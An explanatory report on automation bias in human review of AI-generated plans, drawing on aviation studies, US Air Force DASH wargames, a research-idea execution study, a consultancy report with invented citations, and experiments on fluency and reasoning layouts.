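# Automation bias in the review of AI-generated plans: how speed and polish hide substantive errors

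## What is automation bias, and why are plans hard to check?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s while studying how pilots use cockpit decision aids, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, control rooms and military command posts. It matters wherever a person makes the final decision on a machine's proposal. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

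Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that are trained on text and write answers, plans and explanations. They have brought automation bias to people who work outside aviation. A doctor, a head teacher or an emergency planner can now ask for a complete plan and get it in seconds. Their remaining task is to read the plan and decide whether to approve it.

### From control rooms to language models

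Concern about automation bias predates the term. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described process plants where engineers had automated routine control and left a human operator to monitor it. She doubted that anyone could do this well, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

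Bainbridge also argued that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, because engineers install the computer to decide faster and take more into account than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look "acceptable". But if human judgment was too weak for the task to begin with, it is unclear how reliable that judgment is. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer in this way "an impossible task".

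The half-hour limit concerns people waiting for rare signals, which is a different task from reading a ten-page plan. The point about acceptability applies better to reviewing plans. People often ask an LLM for a plan because they lack the time or knowledge to write one, and they then have to judge the result with the same limited time and knowledge.

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, tested such worries in experiments and coined the term "automation bias". In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the bias arises from the interaction of the person, the situation and the automation, and that attention plays a central role.

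LLMs change what people review. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer. They used to write the patient message or work out the diagnosis, and now they accept, reject or revise a draft. The agency points out that this relies on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### The care-home plan

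In an invented example, a care home with 60 residents, 18 of whom use wheelchairs, has to evacuate before a flood. The home has three minibuses, each with room for 4 wheelchairs and 8 seated passengers, and the school that will receive the residents is a 25-minute drive away. The manager asks an LLM for an evacuation plan. The plan reads well, and its timetable shows everyone at the school after 25 minutes, with each minibus making one run.

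The timetable is wrong. One run carries 3 × 4 = 12 wheelchairs and 3 × 8 = 24 seated passengers, or 36 people, which leaves 24 residents at the home, 6 of them in wheelchairs. Two runs have room for 24 wheelchairs and 48 seated passengers, which is enough for everyone. But the buses must drive out, back and out again, so the last residents arrive after 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 minutes, not counting loading or unloading. If staff need $L$ minutes to load the buses and $U$ minutes to unload them, the last arrival is at $75 + 2L + U$ minutes. With 15 minutes for loading and 10 for unloading, that is 115 minutes.

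The plan has two more faults. The school is in the same flood zone as the home, so the whole plan has a false premise, however well its steps fit together. Four residents also depend on oxygen, which nobody has arranged for the buses or the school. This is a missing element, which is something a plan needs but does not contain, such as a step, a resource or a constraint.

All three faults are substantive errors, meaning faults that would make the plan fail or do harm if someone carried it out. A typo in the school's name would not be one if the drivers could still find the school.

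### What a reviewer can get wrong

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two kinds of mistake people make with an automated aid. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. An error of omission happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it.

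The care-home manager commits an error of commission if she approves the single run, since the bus sizes that contradict it are in front of her. She also commits one if she approves the school without looking at a flood map she has, or looks at the map and trusts the plan anyway. She commits an error of omission if she never thinks of oxygen because no warning about it appeared. Both terms describe what the reviewer did, whereas a missing element is a gap in the plan itself. A reviewer who notices a missing element does not commit an error of omission.

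Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which AHRQ defines as the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. AHRQ lists automation bias separately, as over-reliance on automation. A complacent manager does not look at the bus figures, while a biased one may look at them and still side with the plan. Someone who sees only the manager's signature can't tell which happened, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and bias as overlapping.

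Overreliance means accepting machine output that is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A manager who rejects every AI-written plan never over-relies, but she also gets no use from the good ones. Each part of a plan can be right or wrong, and the reviewer can accept or reject it, so a review of each part has four possible outcomes.

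| | Reviewer challenges it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **The part is wrong** | Error caught | Error missed |
| **The part is right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer notices. It means little without the number of false alarms. Suppose the manager queries the single run, which is an error, as well as the 25-minute drive and the count of wheelchairs, which are both correct. She has caught one of the three real errors and raised two false alarms, each of which takes time she may not have before a flood.

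A more suspicious manager could mark every line of the plan as wrong. She would raise as many false alarms as possible and still catch only two of the three errors, because no line mentions oxygen and she has nothing to mark. The table fits wrong statements well but missing elements rather badly, and any study that scores reviewers line by line has the same problem.

Researchers call it an override when a reviewer rejects or changes what the AI proposed. An override can be a caught error or a false alarm, so a high override rate doesn't prove that the review was careful.

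### How researchers measure the bias

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to plant errors and count how many people notice. Skitka did this with 80 students at a simulated flight display. The students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, report each waypoint as they passed it on a map, and press a button when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid gave no alert for six and gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted for another six. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

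The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. The students without it, who got no announcements, missed 0.18 of the same six. This comparison makes the experiment convincing because it rules out the explanation that the events were hard to see. The wrong instructions allow no such comparison, since the students without the aid received no instructions from it. Still, the students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

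The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated how many events it announced, guessing about 81% when the actual figure was 94%. They still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 without it. Whether that improvement is worthwhile depends on the consequences of the missed events, and in an evacuation a few bad misses could outweigh many small gains.

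It is unclear how far this carries over to plans. The students had one hand on a joystick and only seconds for each event, which would tend to cause more mistakes than a manager would make at a desk. But they also had an on-screen gauge that was always right, which the manager does not have.

In another method, researchers record a person's judgment before showing them any advice, then count how often a correct first judgment changes to match wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct first judgments at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. As in Skitka's experiment, overall performance improved. Part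 of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because an expert who repeats an estimate after two weeks can give a different answer even without advice.

Where the judgment is a number, researchers can also measure how far it moves. The usual measure is the weight of advice,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. If the manager first reckons that the last resident will arrive after 75 minutes, reads 25 in the plan and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 75) / (25 − 75) = 0.5. With a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's number had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own first one. That is a measure of reliance and not yet of error. Moving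 halfway towards good, independent advice is generally sensible, and the formula gives the same 0.5 whether the advice was good or terrible.

Planted errors are the more natural method for plans, because a reviewer who receives a finished plan has usually not written one of her own and so has no first judgment to overturn. A researcher can also test for omissions by deleting a step from a sound plan and seeing which reviewers ask for it.

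### Why a plan is harder to check than a diagnosis

A diagnosis is mostly a claim about the present that a biopsy or the course of the illness will often settle, whereas a plan is a set of linked claims about what will happen if people act in a certain way. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) ran an early experiment on whole plans, described in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*.

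Thirty airline pilots worked through four cases in which bad weather lay on or near the planned route. Ten pilots sketched new routes themselves, while the software worked out fuel and arrival times. Ten could also ask the software for a route within set limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, plus a computer-generated route on screen from the start. In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the experimenters knew this route was poor. The software treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could easily grow together.

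Of the ten pilots who were automatically given the poor route, four chose it, compared with three of the ten who could request routes and one of the ten who only sketched routes. With groups this small, a gap of three pilots could well be chance. How the pilots reached their choice is more informative. Nine of the ten with the automatic route worked out clearly different alternatives in detail, more than in either other group. Several of them found the better western route but rejected it because of moderate turbulence in its last third. They fell back on the automatic route and did not count the uncertain weather around it as a reason to reject it. Layton and colleagues refused to call this blind acceptance, since the pilots did check, though they checked the alternative more strictly than the default.

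In another case the software helped. Four of the ten sketching pilots turned south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took 8 minutes longer, and three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. All ten pilots with the automatic route went north.

The Cheyenne flight also shows how the steps of a plan depend on one another. A route that avoided the storms at the beginning had to pass through more severe ones later. One pilot in the sketching group, who had no suggestion from the computer, built his route by asking at each point only where to go next. Each choice made sense on its own, but together they led him between the same two thunderstorms. Reading the care-home plan line by line carries the same risk. Once the manager corrects the number of runs, other lines that looked fine also have to change. The latest safe departure becomes 50 minutes earlier, and somebody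 has to look after the first 36 residents at the school while other staff stay with the remaining 24.

Plans are also hard to check because there is no answer key to compare them with. In the experiment's last case, a single storm stood near Dallas. Going south used about 2% more fuel than going north and took 3 minutes longer, but the storm was drifting north. After weighing this, one pilot took the northern route and another went south to be sure of avoiding the weather. Neither was plainly wrong. When two reviewers disagree about a plan, one of them may have missed something, or they may just want different things from it.

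Results also come late, if at all. The flood may arrive next week or in ten years, and by then the manager may have approved many other plans without learning which would have worked. Bainbridge observed that an operator's working knowledge develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness. Even when a plan is carried out, people change it as they go, so the outcome is less informative. Flight crews rarely follow the initial plan exactly, as Layton and colleagues note, so a safe landing is weak evidence that the plan was sound.

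Missing elements are probably the hardest part of a plan to check. A reviewer can find the problem with the bus timetable using a pocket calculator and the problem with the school using a flood map, but nothing on the page shows that the oxygen is missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment on this kind of gap. Students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated what share of failures each one caused. One group saw six named causes and a category for all other problems. Other groups saw only three of the six, plus the same catch-all category. The instructions told every group that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

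If the students had noticed the missing causes, they would have added those causes' share to "all other problems". In one version, that category should have grown sixfold, from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled, and the students attributed most of the difference to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. Both groups were estimating percentages, though, and nobody had asked them to look for gaps, so a reviewer who looks for them may do better.

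## How good are AI-generated plans, and where do they go wrong?

The harm a careless review does depends on how often the plans are wrong. Approving 100 AI-written plans unread lets through three bad ones if 97 would work, but fifty if only half would. There are few estimates of how often whole professional plans would work. The closest ones come from three experiments the US Air Force held in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, programmers from private companies and the Air Force built software for air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

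### The Air Force experiments

In DASH-1, held in April, the software had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the Air Force's own account, Henley (2025) reported that average decision time fell seven-fold and the software generated three times as many valid solutions as people did alone. The officer in charge said that machine errors were "on par with human error".

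The account gives neither error rate. If the rate stayed the same while the number of valid solutions tripled, the number of invalid ones that someone has to find also tripled. Practice may also explain part of the gain in speed, because the battle managers used the software in their second scenario, after practising on the first.

The July wargame, DASH-2, was about choosing the best available weapon for a given target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes software that ranked the options for a battle manager, often with reasons for the ranking. Staff working without the software produced three courses of action, the military term for candidate plans, in about 16 minutes. The AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).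 The staff therefore took about 320 seconds per plan and the AI tools about 0.8, making the tools about 400 times as fast.

Some of the fast plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general on the project gave the example of a plan that proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather. The aircraft, weapon and target could each look right in such a plan, so a reviewer would have to consider the weather to see the problem. Breaking Defense called the errors subtle rather than blatant, and noted that this makes them harder to correct without expertise.

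Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favourable. It reported that the software was as accurate as people, and that a single change to one tool would have raised that tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. These statements can all be true, because people also make unworkable plans.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of those would be invalid. The software ranked the solutions, so nobody would read all 300. The share of sound plans among the top few therefore matters far more than the overall share, but the Air Force did not report how many of the top-ranked plans were sound.

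DASH-3, in September, came closest to testing whole plans. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom produced sequences of actions for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best AI system reached 97% and that the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

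The 97% figure is for the best of the competing systems, and the Air Force gave no average for the rest. A commander who bought one of the others might get much worse plans. The winning company had also standardised the briefing material and adjusted every spreadsheet so that its software could use them, according to Colonel John Ohlund, the officer directing the programme, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

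The Air Force ran the test, judged the plans and published the result. Neither its own account nor Breaking Defense's identifies the judges, their criteria, or whether they knew which plans were AI-generated. Both also omit the number of plans, so readers can't work out how precise the 97% figure is.

The 48% is also a poor guide to how staff perform in their normal jobs. Ohlund said that the organisers deliberately took the operators outside their usual training, gave them an hour and put them under pressure. The operators had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents and work with unclassified approximations of the systems they knew. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The AI systems received the same documents but were not affected by forgetting or stress.

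Weather had exposed the infrared fault in DASH-2 but played a limited part in DASH-3. The simulation could not fully include it, so people added it by hand as airfield closures and delays. The high score therefore doesn't show that the tools had stopped proposing infrared weapons in cloudy weather.

Even with these reservations, the gap between 97% and 48% is hard to dismiss. A DASH-3 operator who rejected one of the best system's plans without a specific reason and wrote another would, on average, have raised the chance of an invalid plan from 3% to 52%. That comparison doesn't apply to an operator who had spotted a particular fault in the plan.

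Reviewers may well come to trust such tools as they work with them. One US lieutenant arrived at DASH-3 sceptical, then found some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust. She was treating them as a starting point, which is sensible if the operator has time to improve them.

The Air Force continued the series in 2026 with a chain of tools, in which one identified a situation, another matched forces to it and a third wrote the courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a battle manager whose team completed five or six tasks in the time that one had taken before. Neither that article nor Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of a later DASH, reports how many of the plans were viable. In a chain of tools, a mistake in identifying the situation would carry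 through to every plan that followed.

### Research ideas before and after someone carried them out

Nobody flew the DASH plans, so even the viability figures rest on judgments of written plans. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested such judgments by having proposals carried out. The proposals were for research on language models, and were written either by experts or by an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated them without knowing who or what had written them. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a proposal to carry out, 19 by humans and 24 by the AI.

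The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and they submitted their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers scored the finished projects, with four or five reviewers per project, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
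|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| **Excitement** | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| **Effectiveness** | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| **Overall** | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterward they scored lower on all four, although with only 43 projects those differences could be chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further. Their overall score dropped by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). Scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, so a good initial rating was a poor guide to how an individual project would turn out.

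The reviewers did not know which proposals came from an AI, so automation bias, in the simple sense of deferring to a machine, can't explain the high initial scores. Something in the proposals must have appealed to them.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers of an untested idea have to guess whether it will work, and many assumed it would. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results. They also noticed problems that reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked: missing comparisons with earlier methods, poorly chosen measures and high computing costs.

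The AI was also worse at keeping to the available time and money. The human experts and the AI had both been asked to propose projects that would fit into three months, but six of the AI proposals called for people, such as native speakers of various languages, to judge the results. The researchers used automatic scoring instead in all six. In one case, the panel of native speakers had been a major reason for the proposal's high excitement scores, and a later reviewer marked the project down for not having it. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six projects, and the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

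Differences in effort could have played a part, since the researchers averaged 94 hours on an AI idea and 113 on a human one. But the reviewers rated the two sets of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so careless execution of the AI ideas is an unlikely explanation. A bigger limitation is that all the proposals were about new ways of prompting language models. It is unknown whether reviewers overrate AI-written treatment plans or lesson plans in the same way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old, and a current model's ideas might lose fewer points.

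Later papers have discussed the result without repeating the experiment. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) restates the before-and-after scores and describes how to use experimental results to improve ideas as an open problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall distribution of AI-generated ideas with that of ideas in published papers, which doesn't show whether any individual AI-generated idea works.

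### A health workforce plan with invented sources

In May 2025 the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors, published a 526-page plan for its health workforce. The consulting firm Deloitte had produced it for nearly C$1.6 million. Six months later The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that at least four of the research papers the plan cited did not exist or appeared not to.

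One of the papers supposedly showed that incentives to recruit and keep staff save money in the longer term. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as a co-author, told the outlet that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one. Another paper was cited to support the claim that recruiting locally is usually the cheapest strategy. One of its supposed authors, Gail Tomblin Murphy, said it did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six colleagues listed with her. A third citation, about respiratory therapists' workload during the pandemic, linked to a journal article on a different subject.

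These citations would have been hard to doubt just from reading them. The researchers were real and had worked in related fields, the titles were plausible, and the claims were typical of such papers. MacLeod could tell at once that hers was false, but a civil servant would have had to look it up.

Deloitte admitted the errors but said that AI "was not used to write the report" and had only supported a small number of citations, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. By that account, human consultants wrote the plan and AI introduced the errors, so the case is weaker evidence about plans written entirely by AI. It is still good evidence about review, because neither the firm nor its client caught the false citations before the report was published.

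It is debatable whether the errors were substantive. Deloitte stood by its recommendations. The health department argued that the work's lasting value was its model for forecasting staff needs, which the citations did not affect. The claim about respiratory therapists was uncontroversial and probably true. The claims about cost are more serious, because a province deciding how to spend its recruitment budget would want to know whether anyone had compared the costs.

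The consequences mostly affected future contracts. *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the province's 2023 agreement with Deloitte had contained nothing about AI. Bidders must now declare any plan to use AI, and the province can audit that use. In March 2026 the government was still considering whether to seek compensation. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) reported that the provincial accounting watchdog took up a complaint but concluded in May that it had no jurisdiction, because Deloitte's consulting company had done the work and only its accounting firm was registered with the watchdog.

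A few months before the Deloitte story, reporters had also found false citations in the province's ten-year education plan. Its lead authors said the errors had probably entered the text inside government after they submitted their draft, and the education department appeared to confirm this, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. If so, even a perfect review of that draft would have missed the errors. Such cases become public only when somebody checks, so they don't show how many plans contain invented sources.

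### The quality of AI work in late 2026

AI systems have improved a great deal since the 2025 experiments. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how well AI agents complete real freelance projects. The benchmark contains 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, and human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

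When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, the record was 16.1%, according to The Decoder. In November, Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that its newest model scored 41.3%, about twice the next-best score in its comparison.

The other 59% of projects do not all contain substantive errors, because an evaluator may find a logo or an animation worse than the professional's even if nothing in it is wrong. A client could also accept a polished result with a hidden mistake. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists work such as architecture, video, data analysis and web applications, so the index covers finished products much more than plans.

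*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks in this and similar tests are well defined and relatively self-contained. A treatment plan or an emergency plan often depends on facts missing from the request, such as what the patient will agree to or which road floods first. A model could do very well on the index and still leave those facts out.

### Five kinds of fault

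Faults in AI-generated plans differ in how much of the evidence for them appears in the plan itself. Sorting faults this way is more useful to a reviewer than sorting them by seriousness, because any type of fault can be trivial or disastrous.

| Fault | Example | Does it show on the surface? |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong calculation** | A timetable that allows one bus run where two are needed | Yes, if the plan gives the figures and the reviewer redoes the sum |
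| **Unmet constraint** | A three-month project that needs a large panel of native speakers | Partly: the reviewer can see what the plan requires but has to know the limit |
| **False premise** | A shelter that lies in the flood zone | No: a false statement can read just like a true one |
| **Invented source** | A paper that its supposed authors never wrote | No: the reviewer has to look for the source |
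| **Missing element** | A research proposal with no comparison against established methods | No: there is nothing on the page to question |

These kinds of error can overlap. A plan that proposes an infrared weapon for a cloudy day breaks a known constraint if the briefing included the weather forecast. It has a false premise if it assumes a clear sky, and a missing element if it should have included a weather check but did not. The weapon is equally useless in all three cases, but the reviewer would find the problem by checking the plan against the briefing in the first, the forecast in the second, and their own knowledge of what such a plan should contain in the third.

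Faults that aren't obvious from reading a plan vary in how hard they are to find. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes and needs no knowledge of health economics, so a junior clerk could have caught the false citations in the Deloitte plan. A false premise can take much longer to find, because a plan rests on many assumptions and the text rarely shows which are doubtful. A reviewer may have no obvious place to look for a missing element unless they have a list of what the plan should contain or have seen a similar plan fail.

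## Why do polish and quick delivery make a plan seem sound?

Reviewers read a plan's wording, which does not reveal most substantive errors. An LLM writes clear, well-organised prose whether or not the content is right. Psychologists would suspect that the AI-written research proposals in the study by Si and colleagues appealed at first partly because of their fluency, meaning how easy they were to read and understand.

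### From easy reading to a feeling of truth

Readers have a rough sense of how much effort a text takes to read. Clear print, familiar words, simple sentences and having met a claim before all reduce that effort. Readers often notice the ease but not its cause, so when they can't easily check whether a claim is true, they may take the ease as a sign that it is. This habit is reasonable in ordinary life, because people tend to hear true things more often than any particular falsehood, so true statements usually feel more familiar. But it misleads readers when something other than truth has made the text easy to read.

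Repetition can make a statement seem more likely to be true. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The ratings rose over time for statements that appeared in every session, but not for the others. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

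Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to call the easy-to-read statements true.

Both effects could make the care-home plan seem sounder. An LLM might give the 25-minute evacuation time in the summary, the timetable and the conclusion. By the third mention the number is familiar, although the plan has offered no new evidence for it. But the people in these experiments were judging trivia they could not check, whereas the manager has the bus sizes in front of her. A simple division may be enough to overcome the feeling of familiarity.

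Easy reading may also make people think they understand more than they do. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out how each one worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they do.

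Their participants had not read any polished text, so the illusion doesn't depend on fluency. A smooth plan probably makes it worse, since a manager who follows every sentence may assume she could explain how the evacuation would run. She would find the gap if she tried to explain how three minibuses carry 60 people in one run.

But finding such a gap may not change her decision. An earlier study reported that people moderated their political views after trying to explain how a policy would work. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiments in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Participants again said they understood less than they had thought, but their views did not become more moderate.

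Some related research on mental ease has held up less well. Many studies reported that people judge things by how easily examples come to mind. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, can fully explain 200 significant findings of this kind. The only replication with methods registered in advance was consistent with this explanation. Recalling examples is different from reading a sentence, so this does not refute the experiments on repetition or print, but it is a reason for caution about the general claim that people treat any feeling of ease as information.

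The most direct test for professional review would keep an analysis the same, including its errors, and change only how well it is written. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026), an information systems conference paper, describes a plan to give experts more and less eloquent versions of an AI's analysis that contains a logical error, but it reports no results. The experiments that do have results changed the layout, the length or the amount of reasoning shown.

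### Tidy layouts and the search for errors

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of laying out an AI's reasoning. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 short problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering, and kept 27 that it solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted a single error in some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem.

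Fifty people recruited through announcements in university classes took part. For the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, some correct and some with an error, and had to pick the faulty step or say that there was none.

Plain step-by-step text works through the problem from start to finish. Plan-and-Solve outlines an approach, then carries it out. Least-to-Most breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order, while Buffer of Thoughts fills in a general template for that type of problem. The majority-vote format shows one of several attempts and how many of them agreed. The last format gives an answer without asking the model for reasoning.

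| Format | Liked best overall | False alarms on correct texts | Found the planted error | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain step-by-step** | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| **Plan-and-Solve** | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| **Least-to-Most** | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| **Buffer of Thoughts** | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| **Majority vote** | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
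| **Direct answer** | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, with 13 votes to 11 for plain text. But people found the faulty step in 57.1% of the flawed Plan-and-Solve texts, compared with 95.5% of the flawed plain ones. They also raised more false alarms with Plan-and-Solve (19.2%) than with plain text (7.7%).

People who read the tidy outline missed more errors and also raised more false alarms, so they were worse at telling correct steps from wrong ones. A manager reading it might question the correct driving time but accept the impossible bus run. Extra trust alone doesn't explain this, because it would have reduced false alarms. People also said they would rely slightly more on the plain text.

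It is not clear why the outline got in the way, but some readers may have lost track of the structure. Only 60% of the responses to Plan-and-Solve identified any point where the reasoning changed direction, even though the format marks the move from planning to carrying out the plan. Losing track would have made it hard to match a step to the part of the outline it was meant to fulfil.

Structure did not always make errors harder to find. People located 90.5% of the planted errors in Least-to-Most texts, nearly as many as in plain text, and most often chose this format as the best for locating errors. It also had the highest rate of false alarms, so they may have been more suspicious when reading it.

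These percentages are rough because each person judged each format once in this task, so a format received at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and faulty texts. The gap in false alarms between plain text and Plan-and-Solve could be due to a few people's answers. The formats also differed in wording and level of detail, so layout may not fully explain the results. The texts averaged fewer than four steps. Most participants were presumably students, and none was responsible for carrying out a plan.

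### How long should the answer be?

A longer answer gives a reviewer more to check but takes more time to read. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 people who worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration. The participants read an LLM's answers to 15 questions adapted from a standard test of critical thinking, and judged whether each answer was correct. Seven answers were wrong because the researchers had changed the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact.

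When the LLM was right, participants agreed with it about 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the length of its answer. When it was wrong, they noticed about 25% of the time for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. Random guessing would have caught half of the wrong answers, so the short and long ones misled people rather than just confusing them.

The planted errors resemble the bus error in the care-home plan, where the correct bus figures contradict the timetable that follows. Some participants noticed such contradictions, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But people often trusted the steps and accepted the conclusion without checking that it followed from them.

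The apparent advantage of medium-length answers is much less certain. The researchers sorted the 15 answers into three groups by word count, rather than writing short, medium and long versions of the same answer. Each group therefore had only two or three wrong answers on average, so one unusually easy question could have produced the peak in the middle. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap: 13% to 42% for short answers, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. Even the longest answer had only 150 words, so the experiment can't show how many pages a plan should have.

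### When the AI shows its reasoning

Showing the AI's reasoning might help a reviewer see what the AI has left out. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 online participants who knew something the AI did not. The participants acted as hiring managers and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

Every candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit. The researchers determined who should be hired with a formula that gave most weight to personality fit. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, the same two scores the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. Participants always made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change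 their decision. One group saw the recommendation alone, another saw it with short reasoning, and a third saw it with longer reasoning.

The extra score plays the same role here as the care-home manager's knowledge that four residents need oxygen. Participants used the score, and those who saw no reasoning then agreed with the AI in 77.3% of final decisions, down from 88.7%. Agreement stayed higher in the groups that saw reasoning, at 81.3% for the short version and 81.7% for the long one. The AI knew nothing about personality fit, so its reasoning could not have addressed it, yet the reasoning made people more willing to accept the recommendation.

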